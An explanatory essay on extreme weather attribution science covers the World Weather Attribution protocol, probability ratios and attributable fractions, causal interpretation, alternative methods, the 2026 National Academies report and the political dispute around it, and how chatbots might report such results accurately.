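The idea dates from 2003, when the climate scientist Myles Allen asked in the journal Nature whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. He proposed running a climate model many times under present conditions and many times under the conditions that would have existed without human emissions, then comparing how often a given kind of event happens in each set of runs. Nobody can rerun July 2025 without the extra greenhouse gases, so this method applies the counterfactual test to simulated summers instead.

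In 2004, Peter Stott and colleagues applied the idea to the European heat wave of the previous summer. They found that human influence had more than doubled the likelihood of such an event. They also expressed the result as a share, concluding that more than half the risk of such a hot summer was very likely attributable to human influence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Big Temps, Big Storms, and Climate Change* describes their study as the first to isolate the role of climate change in a single event.

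Doubling the likelihood and accounting for half the risk are the same finding. Write p₁ for the chance of the event in a given year of today's climate, and p₀ for its chance in a climate without human-caused warming. Then:

probability ratio = p₁ / p₀

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀ / p₁

A probability ratio of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 0.5, and a ratio above 2 gives a fraction above 0.5.

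### Choosing and defining the event

*A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) sets out WWA's procedure in eight steps. The first is the trigger for starting a study. The group chooses events by how much harm they did, using measures such as the number of people affected, and tries not to favour events where it expects to find an effect of warming. Its studies will still lean towards events that warming has made more common, because events that have become rarer seldom come up for study. The team also checks that a study is feasible, which requires a long enough weather record, models that can reproduce that kind of extreme, local partners, and people with the time to do the work.

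Next, the team defines the event. It chooses a variable, an area, a period and sometimes a season, and uses the observed value as a threshold. For a heat wave around the western Mediterranean in April 2023, WWA took the daily maximum temperature averaged over 26 to 28 April in a region covering parts of Spain, Portugal, Morocco and Algeria. WWA then asked how warming had changed the chance of a value at least that high.

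These choices affect the answer. Averaging over a larger area smooths out local randomness, so the effect of warming stands out more and the probability ratio rises. Drawing the boundaries tightly around the most extreme part of a storm makes the event look rarer. WWA mostly tries to define the event by the weather that caused the harm. For a river flood, that usually means the rain that fell on the river's catchment over the time the river takes to respond. In the Texas Hill Country, this would be a few hours of rain over a handful of creeks. Observations and models often can't resolve anything so brief, so researchers use the nearest workable period, often a whole day.

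Defining the event by the number of deaths can give misleading results, because preparedness can change faster than the climate. Some researchers have still tried to attribute losses directly, since deaths are what people care about. Philip and colleagues cite evidence that deaths from high temperatures in Paris and Barcelona more than halved after the authorities introduced heat plans following the 2003 heat wave, while deaths in cities without plans stayed level or rose somewhat. A formula linking temperature to deaths in 1990 would therefore give the wrong answer for 2020.

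### Finding the trend

The third step is to look for a trend in the weather record, and the simplest way is to count extreme events. *Climate change attribution*, a Royal Statistical Society explainer by Domingo, Parnell and Stephenson, uses the hottest day of each year at London's Heathrow airport. The temperature on that day passed 35°C in one of the 32 years to 1991 and in six of the 33 years after that, nearly a sixfold increase in frequency. But one more such year in the earlier period would have cut the ratio to about three.

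Attribution researchers therefore fit a curve to the whole series, so that the moderately hot years also help to show how the extremes behave. For yearly maxima WWA typically uses the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here P(x) is the probability that the year's maximum is no higher than x. μ sets the curve's position, σ sets its spread, and ξ sets how quickly the most extreme values become rare. The chance of passing the threshold in any year is 1 − P(threshold). The return period is one divided by that chance, so an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 50 has a return period of 50 years.

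To bring in warming, the researchers let the curve depend on the global mean temperature, T′, which they smooth over four years to remove the ups and downs caused by El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. For heat they assume that the whole curve shifts as the world warms:

μ = μ₀ + αT′, with σ and ξ constant

For rain they assume that it stretches, so that all the extremes grow by the same percentage:

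μ = μ₀ exp(αT′/μ₀) and σ = σ₀ exp(αT′/μ₀), with ξ constant

The exponential form matches how the air's capacity for moisture grows with temperature. The record determines α, the strength of the trend. The fitted curve gives p₁ at today's global temperature and an estimate of p₀ at the temperature of about 1900. For Heathrow, the fitted model in Domingo and colleagues' explainer puts the chance of passing 35°C at 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025, a ratio of about nine.

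The team estimates the uncertainty by drawing years from the record at random, with some years repeated and others missing, and fitting the curve again. It does this about a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. WWA leaves the event that prompted the study out of the fit. The study was done only because that extreme happened, so including it would make the trend look steeper.

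Researchers studied the August 2016 floods in southern Louisiana, for example, using data from 19 weather stations along the central Gulf Coast, each with at least 80 years of records. They estimated that three-day rainfall that heavy had a return period of about 500 years. They also estimated that it had become 2.8 times more likely since 1900 (95% interval 1.7 to 3.8), which is equivalent to a 17% increase in the amount of rain (interval 10% to 21%).

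Researchers can't tell what caused a trend from the weather record alone. Irrigation and air pollution have affected extreme heat in India about as much as global warming has. In Europe, rougher land surfaces seem to have affected the winds in winter storms much more than climate change has. Researchers need climate models to separate the effect of warming from the effects of other factors.

### Checking and running the models

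WWA starts with as many models as it can get and expects to reject many of them. For example, a model that divides the world into squares 200 km across cannot represent a tropical cyclone with features 25 km wide. The team also fits the same curve to each model's output and checks that the curve's spread and shape match those of the real record, within the uncertainties. It then checks, as far as it can, whether the model produces extremes for the right physical reasons. If fewer than two models pass, Philip and colleagues don't regard the result as robust, because a single model usually understates the uncertainty.

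Sometimes none of the available models is good enough to use. In a study of Indian heat, the models showed strong warming in the hottest afternoon of the year, while observations showed no trend. The models left out irrigation and probably underestimated the effect of air pollution, so the researchers did not use them.

A model can pass these tests and still be generally too wet or too dry. WWA corrects for this by matching how rare the event is instead of how much rain fell. Ten days of rain over the Brahmaputra basin, which led to floods in Bangladesh in August 2017, averaged 14.2 mm a day and had a return period of about 11 years. In one of the models, an 11-year event averaged 16.9 mm a day, so the team used that as the model's threshold.

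Researchers can attribute an event in two ways. They can compare two sets of simulations, with and without human influence, as Allen proposed. They can also run continuous simulations from the nineteenth century to the present and fit curves to them as they do to the real record. A study of flooding in northern Britain during Storm Desmond in December 2015 used the first method. Heavy rain that occurs on average once every five years in the present climate would have occurred about once every ten years without human-caused warming. Allowing for uncertainty, warming had made such rain between 1.3 and 3.5 times more likely.

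### Combining the results

By now the team has one estimate from each set of observations and each model. In the synthesis, it checks whether these estimates differ by more than their uncertainty ranges can explain. If they don't, the team averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If they do, the models must differ for some reason other than chance, so the team widens the final range. If the models and the observations show incompatible trends, as they did for the winds of a storm that crossed Europe in January 2018, the team gives no combined number.

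After the steps on the hazard, the seventh covers exposure and vulnerability, which can matter more. When São Paulo ran short of water in 2014 and 2015, researchers found no trend in low rainfall over the area that feeds the city's supply. But the number of users and the amount of water each one used had grown until demand exceeded what the system could provide.

WWA's early studies covered these matters in a few lines. Singh and colleagues describe the fuller procedure it now uses. The team scans news and official reports, recruits local experts (usually two to eight), works through a list of questions for that type of hazard, and has outsiders review the draft. It also counts the people living in the affected area. For a drought in southern Madagascar between 2019 and 2021, WWA found that climate change had not significantly increased the chance of so little rain. The team pointed instead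 to poverty affecting 90% of the population, bad roads that raised food prices, locusts and armyworms, and the loss of casual work during the pandemic.

This step comes closest to what people usually want to know after a disaster, but it is the least exact. It relies partly on the same early news reports as everyone else, and it aims to identify the factors that probably mattered, not to measure how much each one did. Singh and colleagues say that WWA does not attribute the deaths or damage themselves to climate change, partly because the methods for doing so are not robust enough.

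### A worked example

Suppose 200 mm of rain falls on a town in one day and floods it. Researchers conclude that the yearly chance of at least that much rain is 1 in 50 today (p₁ = 0.02) and would have been 1 in 200 without warming (p₀ = 0.005).

probability ratio = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4

attributable fraction = 1 − 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.75

Newspapers would report that climate change had made the rain four times more likely. Such rain would still be rare, with a 2% chance of occurring in any given year.

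Many people would read the 0.75 as the probability that climate change caused this flood. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) works out when that reading is correct. The probability of necessary causation is the chance that the flood would not have happened without warming, given that both happened. The probability of sufficient causation is the chance that warming would have produced a flood, given that there had been neither warming nor a flood.

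Both are easiest to see by counting. Imagine simulating the same 1,000 years of weather twice, once in the cooler climate and once in the warmer one. The cooler run has 5 floods and the warmer run has 20. If warming never prevents a flood, the original 5 also occur in the warmer run, and the other 15 are new. Pick any of the 20 floods in the warmer run, and the chance that it is one of the new ones is 15/20, or 0.75. That is the probability of necessary causation. Now pick any of the 995 years without a flood in the cooler run. The chance that warming would have added one is 15/995, or about 0.015, which is the probability of sufficient causation. The general formula gives the same result:

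1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.98/0.995 ≈ 0.015

The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first, exogeneity, is that nothing that influences the weather also determines whether the warming is present. This is true in a model experiment because the researchers set the greenhouse gases themselves. The second, monotonicity, is that warming never prevents a flood that would otherwise have happened. Hannart and colleagues think this is realistic for a broad class of events. If it is false, some of the original 5 floods disappear in the warmer run, so more than 15 of the 20 floods in that run must be new, and the two calculated probabilities are minimums.

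So warming was probably necessary for this flood but far from sufficient. Hannart and colleagues give the example of a man who fires a gun in a place that looks deserted and hits someone a kilometre away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, so it was hardly a sufficient cause, but the victim would have been unharmed without it. A court trying the gunman cares about necessity, but a government deciding what to do about future floods also needs to know about sufficiency, which bears on how often they will come if it does nothing.

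The probabilities of necessary and sufficient causation both depend on the period considered. If the yearly odds stay the same, the chance of at least one such flood in 50 years is about 64% in the warmer climate and 22% in the cooler one. The probability of necessary causation then falls to about 0.65, and that of sufficient causation rises to about 0.53. Hannart and colleagues did a similar calculation for the 2003 heat wave, with illustrative odds of 1 in 125 and 1 in 1,250. For that one summer, they got 0.9 for necessary causation and 0.007 for sufficient causation. For at least one such heat wave in 200 years, both were about 0.8. The numbers are therefore quite different for whether climate change caused "this flood" and whether it caused "the town to flood at some point in our lifetimes", although the two questions sound alike.

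Hannart and colleagues use this to criticise the cautious claim, which scientists often make, that emissions didn't cause a particular event and only made events of that kind more likely. When the probability of necessary causation is 0.75, this claim is too timid and may well be false, since emissions probably did cause the event in the sense that it would not have happened without them.

### Why the figure is not a share of the damage

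The attributable fraction of 75% concerns whether the rain reached 200 mm, so it doesn't mean that warming caused 75% of the deaths or damage. It also doesn't give the amount that would have fallen otherwise, which could have been 199 mm or none.

The extra rain is usually much smaller than the change in likelihood suggests. Suppose the town's yearly maxima follow the curve above with ξ equal to zero and σ equal to 0.3 times μ, which is plausible for daily rain. For the odds to rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, extreme rain has to become about 19% heavier. An equally rare day without warming would have brought about 168 mm. Warming accounts for three-quarters of the chance of passing the threshold, but only about 16% of the water. The Louisiana figures have a similar gap, since a ratio of 2.8 gives an attributable fraction of 0.64, while a 17% increase means that warming added about 15% of the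 rain.

Damage isn't necessarily proportional to rainfall either. If the town's houses flood only when rainfall exceeds the 180 mm its drains can handle, the last 32 mm caused all the damage. If the low streets flood at 100 mm, most of the damage would have happened without warming. "Warming caused 75% of the damage" would be true as a long-run average only if every day above 200 mm did the same damage and every day below it did none.

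Shares of this kind also don't add up to 100%. Suppose the town had a pump that would have kept the streets dry, but it broke down. The breakdown was a necessary cause with a probability close to 1, and warming is still one with a probability of 0.75. Someone who hears "75% climate change" will naturally suppose that only 25% is left for the people who neglected the pump. Likewise, even a high attributable fraction for the rain at Camp Mystic would not weaken the finding that the camp had no evacuation plan.

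### Putting the range into words

The example so far has used exact odds, which no real study has. The table below shows how the wording should change with the evidence. The best estimate of the probability ratio is 4 in the first two rows.

| 95% interval for the probability ratio | Attributable fraction | What one can fairly say |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | 0.50 to 0.89 | Warming made rain this heavy more likely, probably about four times, and at least doubled its chance on the low estimate |
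| 0.8 to 20 | Below 0 to 0.95 | The best estimate is a fourfold increase, but the data can't rule out no change |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | Close to 0 | Warming made little or no difference to the chance of such rain |
| None, because models and observations conflict | None | Nobody can yet put a number on the effect of warming |

An interval from 0.8 to 20 is easy to misreport. World Weather Attribution warns that the lack of a statistically significant result is not evidence that climate change had no influence, especially when there is a physical reason to expect an influence. Weather records are short and rainfall varies a great deal, so a real effect can go undetected. The group now also considers whether models agree with observations, what models project for a warmer future, and whether the result makes physical sense. *When rainfall 'misbehaves'* (Zachariah, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) argues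 for combining evidence in this way for extreme rain, to avoid overstating or understating climate change's role.

The 2020 protocol was less careful on this point. Philip and colleagues list four possible outcomes: warming made the event more likely, made it less likely, did not alter its frequency, or had an effect that nobody can assess with current knowledge. Their example of the third is the 2015 Ethiopian drought, for which the probability ratio could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 5. That range rules out very large changes, but warming could still have made the drought several times more likely, so "did not alter" overstates the study's finding.

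Their other examples, a 2013 cold spell in Peru and a 2017 Mediterranean heat wave, are better. The cold spell had become much less likely, with a ratio of 0.08. For the heat wave, the researchers gave no formal attribution because the models exaggerated the natural variability of extreme heat, but they reported that the chance of such heat had at least quintupled since 1950 in the observations alone.

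Setting out four possible outcomes in advance keeps researchers from looking only for a positive result. Philip and colleagues want the group to put as much effort into publicising negative and inconclusive results as positive ones.

Domingo and colleagues note that news stories often leave out the uncertainty range. The omission can begin in the researchers' own publicity. *Climate change supercharged rainfall that caused deadly West Africa flooding* (2026) is a press release about floods in June 2026 that killed almost 100 people in Togo, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. Its text reports that climate change increased the intensity of the rain by between 4% and 23%. The subheading says only that historical records show an increase of about 23%, so anyone who stops reading there sees just the top of the range.

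When WWA gave only a lower bound, most popular accounts dropped the words "at least", and readers took the most cautious figure for the best estimate. Philip and colleagues also cite research in which a verbal qualification significantly reduced people's trust in a statement, while a numerical range hardly did. If that holds for chatbots, "about four times more likely, with a range of two to nine" should serve users better than a paragraph of hedging.

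### Comparing similar weather

WWA asks how often an event of a certain size happens, whatever weather produced it. ClimaMeter, the group based in France that published a result on the Texas flood within days, starts from the weather pattern. It searches past records for days when the large-scale pattern of air pressure was most like the one during the event. It calls these days analogues. It then compares the rain, wind and temperature on analogues from 1950 to 1987 with those on analogues from a more recent period.

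ClimaMeter used this method after floods on Florida's Atlantic coast between 18 and 20 November 2026. A front had stalled over the state, and low pressure over the Gulf of Mexico and high pressure to the north kept driving moist air onto the coast. Melbourne had its wettest month on record, and the St. Johns River at Cocoa rose to 18.08 feet, breaking a record set in 1953. Faranda and Tabuke (2026), in *2026/11/18-20 Florida Floods*, found that such patterns now bring up to 4% more rain to north-eastern Florida than they did in the earlier period, and that offshore winds are up to 9% stronger. They attributed the heavier rain mainly to human-driven climate change and gave natural variability a minor role.

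They also estimated that climate change was responsible for 1.5% of the rain-related damage. This is the estimated reduction in damage if the same weather had brought slightly less rain, so it isn't comparable to an attributable fraction, which is typically much higher. For the same flood, it could also be true that warming made the rain four times more likely. The 1.5% depends on an assumption about how damage grows with rainfall, and WWA doesn't make such estimates because it considers that step too shaky. The comparison period also already included some human-caused warming, so the method will tend to miss part of the total effect.

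ClimaMeter also uses coarse weather data, with a resolution of about 50 km, so its daily rainfall figures for Florida are far below what individual gauges recorded. This helps explain its result for Texas, where, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, the 7% increase amounted to at most 2 mm a day, a tiny amount compared with what fell on parts of Kerr County. For Florida, the most recent data came from a provisional source, which the group intends to replace once the standard dataset covers the same dates.

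ClimaMeter's findings vary from event to event, which is some reassurance about the method. *2026/09/21 Typhoon Dujuan* (Faranda, Tang and Zanchi, 2026) reported 5% to 15% more rain from the typhoon, which hit the Tokyo region in September 2026, but no statistically significant change in the wind. *2026/09/25 Bangkok Floods* (Faranda, Alberti and Fučkar, 2026) found 20% to 25% more rain for floods around Bangkok that month, and concluded that both climate change and natural variability had probably played a part.

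### Taking the storm as given

The storyline approach also holds the weather pattern fixed, but it studies a single event instead of a set of similar ones. For the Texas storm of 4 July 2025, researchers might use that day's pressure systems and winds to simulate the storm in a weather model, then simulate it again with the sea and air as cool as they would have been without human emissions. The difference in rain between the two simulations is the effect of warming on that storm. As a rough guide, air that has warmed by 1.3°C can hold about 9% more moisture, though the increase in rain from an individual storm may be larger or smaller.

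A storyline study comes close to answering what many people mean when they ask what climate change did to a storm, and it helps explain the physics. However, it does not measure whether such storms are becoming more frequent. If warming also made the weather pattern more or less common, the study would miss that change.

Storyline results can also be misleading because the real conditions were close to ideal for producing an extreme, so almost any change to them, including a cooler climate, can reduce the rain. Philip and colleagues recommend also simulating a climate warmer than today's. If that reduces the rain too, the apparent effect of warming may only reflect how closely the original conditions matched those that produce the most rain. WWA left storylines out of its protocol mainly because they are hard to standardise and need expert interpretation, but it regards them as a complement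 to its own method.

Scientists can give both kinds of answer for the same event. For Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that climate change tripled the likelihood of the extreme rainfall and increased the total by at least 19%, with a best estimate of 37%. A reader who sees only the change in likelihood will get a different impression of how much warming mattered than one who sees only the change in rainfall.

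### Near-real-time estimates

Temperature is the easiest to attribute, and r​ain is harder. Climate Central, a US research nonprofit, already maps automated estimates of how much more frequent climate change has made each day's temperatures. On 3 December 2026, its *Climate change likely making heavy precipitation events more intense and likely world-wide* announced a method that the organisation calls the first to allow near-real-time attribution of rainfall. Its researchers tested the method on 147 extreme events around the world and found that climate change had likely made 45% of them more intense and 35% of them more likely. The organisation says these results are consistent with earlier studies that took weeks or months.

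So more than half of the events did not get a finding of "likely more intense". Warming may still have affected them, for the reasons WWA gives, but the result is a reason for people and chatbots not to assume that climate change intensified every cloudburst. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (July 2026) likewise reports that confidence has grown for some types of weather event, but not for all.

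A fast attribution can still be rigorous if researchers check it with several methods. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) makes this case for a family of statistical tests that use only observations. These tests measure whether knowing one series, such as greenhouse gas levels, improves predictions of another, such as extreme rain. Researchers can run them quickly because they need no climate simulations, but better prediction is weaker evidence than a comparison with a simulated world without emissions. The paper recommends using both kinds of method because agreement between them justifies more confidence.

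### What a chatbot could borrow

A chatbot can give a measured answer without running a climate model. Once a group has published a result, the chatbot can report the best estimate and the range, along with the area, the period and the climate used for comparison. Before that, physics often supports a rough answer. On 5 July 2025 a chatbot could have answered that warming had probably made the Texas rain somewhat heavier, because warmer air holds more moisture, and that nobody had yet measured the effect in this storm. A few days later it could have added ClimaMeter's figure and the group's low confidence in it.

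To calculate an attributable fraction for the staff cuts, someone would need to know the chance that the warnings would fail on such a night with the three posts filled, and the chance with them empty. There is no long record of comparable nights from which to estimate these chances, and no simulator of a forecast office and a county official who is asleep.

A model could still offer a probability based on judgement, as people do when they forecast elections. Developers could test its calibration by comparing many such probabilities with what later inquiries found. Without that record, "a 30% chance that the cuts contributed" would look like one of WWA's results without being based on a similar analysis. The protocol's fourth outcome, that nobody could yet assess the effect, was the part worth copying for the cuts that week.

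## Where weather attribution is weak or disputed

Attribution works much better for some kinds of weather than for others, so a chatbot that cites it can easily sound more certain than the evidence allows. The most thorough guide to these differences is *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts*, published on 16 July 2026 by the National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the US government on science. The committee, chaired by Colorado State University atmospheric scientist James Hurrell, reviewed progress since the Academies' 2016 study.

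### Confidence by type of event

The committee judged how well scientists understand the effect of climate change on each type of event, and how confidently they can attribute a specific event of that type. VX News' *VX Excerpt*, a condensed version of the study, describes a chart of the results in which extreme heat ranks highest on both measures, followed by extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain. Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires are in the middle. Heavy snow and ice rank lower, as do extratropical cyclones, the large storms of the middle latitudes. Severe convective storms, such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, are at the bottom. For every type, confidence in attributing specific events is lower than general understanding.

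Confidence in attribution is highest for heat, because warming affects it directly. It is lower for thunderstorms, which depend on small, fast movements of air that most global climate models do not simulate. It is also lower where weather records are poor, especially in developing countries, and for disasters that combine several hazards or set off further ones.

The ranking of weather events by how confidently they can be attributed has changed little in ten years. Curry (2016), a summary of the earlier study, lists heat and cold first, followed by drought and heavy rain. The committee behind that study also wanted more research on hurricanes and thunderstorms, according to Eurasia Review's *Extreme Weather Events In Context Of Climate Change*. The evidence behind the rankings has improved most. Radar and satellites now cover more places over longer periods, researchers can run many more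 simulations, and they more often check one method against another.

Two press accounts of the new study report different levels of confidence about hurricanes and wildfires, but both are probably right because they concern different claims. Eos reports that confidence in attributing a specific hurricane or wildfire is still low. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* reports that Hurrell put tropical storm intensity and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence. Hot, dry weather makes it easier for a fire to spread, but the fire also depends on what ignited it and how people had managed the land.

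A rapid study after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 found that climate change had made the extreme fire weather 35% more likely, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The result applies only to the weather, so a chatbot that cites it should keep the words "fire weather".

The Texas flood is hard to place in this ranking. It came from heavy rain, which ranks near the top, but the rain fell from thunderstorms that kept forming over a few creeks, and thunderstorms rank at the bottom. An AI system that looked up "heavy rain" and reported high confidence would have used the wrong category.

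### Deaths and losses

The committee was more cautious about extreme event impact attribution, the attempt to estimate how many deaths or how much damage climate change caused. The National Academies call it an emerging field that needs better methods and data. Hurrell told Claims Journal that it "depends on much more than on attributing the physical event itself". Researchers also need to measure exposure and vulnerability, and to know how harm increases with the strength of the hazard.

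The Union of Concerned Scientists cites a 2025 study that traced losses from extreme heat over 31 years to the emissions of one oil company, Chevron. The estimate ran from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion, a more than fourfold range. To calculate the losses, the researchers had to estimate how much the company's emissions warmed the world, how much hotter that made the heat waves, and how much economic output the extra heat cost. Errors at each of these steps carry over into the result. Even the lowest figure is very large, but its accuracy depends on the assumed link between heat and output.

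Right after a disaster, researchers have even less data, because the death toll may still be rising and nobody has surveyed the damage. A chatbot can report what a study found about the rain or the heat, but if nobody has studied the deaths, it shouldn't say how many were due to climate change.

### The dispute over the study

U.S. cities, states and tribes have filed dozens of lawsuits seeking damages from energy companies for harm from climate change. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes one that seeks more than $51.5 billion over a deadly heat wave. Both sides expected the Academies' study to matter in court. When the committee first met in November 2024, Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called its work "institutionalized stealth advocacy" for climate lawsuits, according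 to Eos.

Two committee members left before the study appeared. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*, reports that one was the lead scientist of a Union of Concerned Scientists group that works on climate litigation. The National Academies removed her in January 2025, on the day an oil industry blog criticised her for saying that attribution science "has a role to play in litigation". The other resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the Trump administration would target the committee. Argus Insight, an opposition research firm, sent at least nine records requests to universities where members worked.

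Republican leaders of the House Science Committee took up the complaint in April 2026. They wrote that some members of the Academies' attribution committee had ties to nonprofits that support climate lawsuits, "raising the appearance of impropriety and member bias" (House Science Committee, *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Attribution Committee*). They also objected that the Academies require members only to disclose non-financial conflicts of interest. On the day the study came out, they accused the Academies of withholding documents, and their letter urged people to scrutinise the study's conclusions before relying on them (House Science Committee, 2026).

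Three days later President Trump ordered officials to consider barring the Academies from federal funding. Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026) estimates that about 70% of the Academies' funding is federal. Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) reported that the threat was still unresolved in late September.

The Academies answered the early criticism by saying they were following their normal procedures, including peer review. Harvey and Hiar (2026), in *National Academies finds growing evidence linking climate change to disasters*, report that the study lists lawsuits among the uses of attribution but does not endorse them. "We don't advocate for any particular application," Hurrell told them. In a letter, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee complains that the study calls attribution "potentially relevant" to legal questions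 such as causation and foreseeability (Comer, 2026). But lawyers already use attribution for those questions, so the phrase is weak evidence of bias.

Critics have a better case against a separate publication, the one Trump attacked. It was a chapter on climate science in a manual for federal judges, which the Academies produced with the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The center withdrew the chapter in February 2026, according to Scientific American. In August the National Academy of Sciences announced in *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) that it had taken the chapter off its website pending an independent review. The review would be about how the authors had produced the chapter, "not about the validity of climate science".

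Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, uses emails released by the House Judiciary Committee. He writes that the Academies first invited Michael Burger, who also works with a law firm suing fossil fuel companies, to write the chapter. The center ruled Burger out because of that work, but Pielke says he still helped draft and edit it. If so, the center failed to avoid a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to check how the Academies handled conflicts on the attribution study too, but it isn't evidence that the study's conclusions are wrong.

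Weather attribution has been linked to lawsuits since Myles Allen first proposed the method in an article about suing for damage to the climate. Researchers who hope to help plaintiffs may choose favourable events or publicise their largest numbers, so readers should look for both. But a motive can't make a calculation wrong, and other researchers can repeat it with different models and data. The committee's conclusions also don't seem to favour plaintiffs, since it was most cautious about attributing deaths and losses, which a claim for damages depends on.

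Some climate scientists think the committee was too cautious. Michael Mann, in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change* (2026), calls the report comprehensive and objective overall but suggests that political attacks led the committee to understate some conclusions, perhaps without noticing. His main example is his own research on the jet stream, the band of fast winds high in the atmosphere. He argues that warming makes large waves in the jet stream more likely to get stuck, which keeps heat or rain over one place. Climate models reproduce this poorly, so he thinks most attribution studies underestimate the effect of warming on long summer heat waves and floods.

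His guess about the authors' psychology is hard to test. The technical point is stronger, because a model that leaves out a real mechanism can give a result that is too low. This doesn't show that all attribution results are too low, because models can also exaggerate the effect of warming when they leave out something that counteracts it, as they did with irrigation in India.

### How the question affects the answer

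A team that defines a storm's area and period after seeing where it did the most damage could, deliberately or not, choose the ones that give the most striking result. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2024) list event definitions among six areas of the field that need further work.

Researchers studying the same area and period can still ask different questions. In the summer of 2010, a heat wave in western Russia killed tens of thousands of people. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded in 2011 that it was mainly due to natural variability. The same year, Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% probability that Moscow's record July heat would not have occurred without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues compared the two findings in 2012 and found them compatible, because Dole's team had studied the size of the event while Rahmstorf and Coumou had studied its likelihood. Natural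 variability explained most of how far temperatures had risen above normal, but warming had made a heat wave that severe about three times as likely.

Defenders of attribution reply that no definition of an event is neutral and that researchers can show how much their definition affects the result. World Weather Attribution limits its own choice by basing the definition on the weather that did the harm. A team can also repeat the analysis for a larger area or a longer period. The choice hardly matters if the probability ratio stays between 3 and 5, but if it moves between 1 and 10, the public needs to see both results. It is better for a chatbot to say "warming made three days of rain this heavy across the region about three times more likely" than "warming made the flood three times more likely", because the shorter version leaves out the definition.

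### Which events researchers study

Most attribution studies report an effect of warming. Researchers do not choose events at random, so these studies do not show that warming worsened the same share of all disasters.

Suppose a region has 40 heat waves and 60 windstorms, and warming worsened all of the heat waves and 15 of the windstorms, or 55% of the disasters. Researchers study 30 of the heat waves, because the methods for heat are good, but only 8 of the windstorms, 2 of which warming had worsened. They correctly report an effect in 32 of 38 studies, or 84%, which is much higher than the true share of 55% because heat waves are overrepresented.

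The Union of Concerned Scientists says that findings of no influence are rare because people have changed the atmosphere so fundamentally. That is probably part of the reason, but a preference for studying heat waves and other events that are becoming more common would also make such findings rare. Researchers have also studied far more events in rich countries than in poor ones. When the models fail their tests, a study may produce no number, so any count of numerical results leaves it out.

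The way researchers choose which disasters to study can skew totals across studies, but it doesn't change a single study's comparison of a heat wave in climates with and without warming, provided the team leaves that heat wave out of the fitted trend, as World Weather Attribution does. To estimate the share of disasters that climate change worsened, researchers need to set a rule for which events to include before anyone knows the results. A chatbot asked how many recent disasters climate change worsened shouldn't simply divide the number of studies that found an effect by the total number of studies.

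### Results before peer review

Rapid studies usually appear before outside scientists have reviewed them. The Union of Concerned Scientists answered critics of the field, in its *New National Academy of Sciences Climate Attribution Report* (2026), by saying that attribution rests on "rigorous peer reviewed methods". Reviewers have approved the general procedure, but a team can still apply it badly, and in most rapid studies reviewers have not examined the choice of region, the rejected models or the way the team combined its results.

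Nobody reviews each weather forecast before it comes out, but forecasters learn within days whether they were right, and anyone can score them over a year. Attribution researchers can't check their results this way because they compare the real world with a cooler one that does not exist. Review by other scientists therefore matters more for attribution than for forecasting, even if it comes after publication.

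The National Academies recommend that groups producing routine rapid studies have them peer reviewed periodically, and want more studies that apply several methods to the same event. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they rely on the same weather records, because the results can share the same errors. Until outside scientists have reviewed a rapid result, a chatbot can cite it as preliminary and say whether a second group agrees.

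### Studies that find no clear effect

In May 2023, extreme rain caused deadly floods in Emilia-Romagna, a region of northern Italy. World Weather Attribution examined the three weeks of rain. None of the 19 climate models it used showed a significant change in the likelihood or intensity of such rain in spring. The group titled its report *Limited net role for climate change in heavy spring rainfall in Emilia-Romagna*.

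The word "net" is there because warming can have opposing effects. Warmer air holds more moisture, but the researchers thought that fewer low-pressure systems were now reaching the region in spring, which would offset the increase. In its summary of a study of this rain, the Union of Concerned Scientists says that climate change "didn't affect the event's likelihood or severity". That wording is simpler but claims more than the study can support, because failing to detect an overall change doesn't show that there was none.

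Still, nineteen models that agree are better evidence of little or no effect than one short rainfall record with no trend, although the models may share a flaw. After the Italian floods, a chatbot could reasonably have said that researchers had looked for an effect and found little or none. It should not say the same about a storm if the only evidence is a short, noisy record.

### Events nobody has studied

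No group will study every flood and heat wave, and in the first days after a disaster there is usually no study to cite. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests relying on trend attribution, which asks whether climate change has altered a type of weather over decades. Researchers have found that drier conditions due to climate change nearly doubled the area of forest that burned in western North America over about three decades. This finding makes it more likely that warming contributed to the next fire there, though it does not establish the cause of any one fire.

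The inference has two steps. Researchers first establish that warming has changed a type of event in a region, and someone then assumes that the new event is typical of that type. If warming has made heat waves of a certain severity five times more likely in a region, the attributable fraction is 0.8. With no other information, 0.8 is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a new heat wave of that severity would not have happened without warming, under the assumptions that Hannart and colleagues set out for single events.

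| Type of event | What established trends usually support | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Heat wave | Warming made it hotter and more likely | How much hotter it was, or how many people died as a result |
| Large-scale heavy rain | Warming probably made the rain heavier | The size of the effect, or that it occurred in this region and season |
| Hurricane | Warmer seas can help storms strengthen quickly, and higher seas worsen coastal flooding | That warming caused this hurricane to form |
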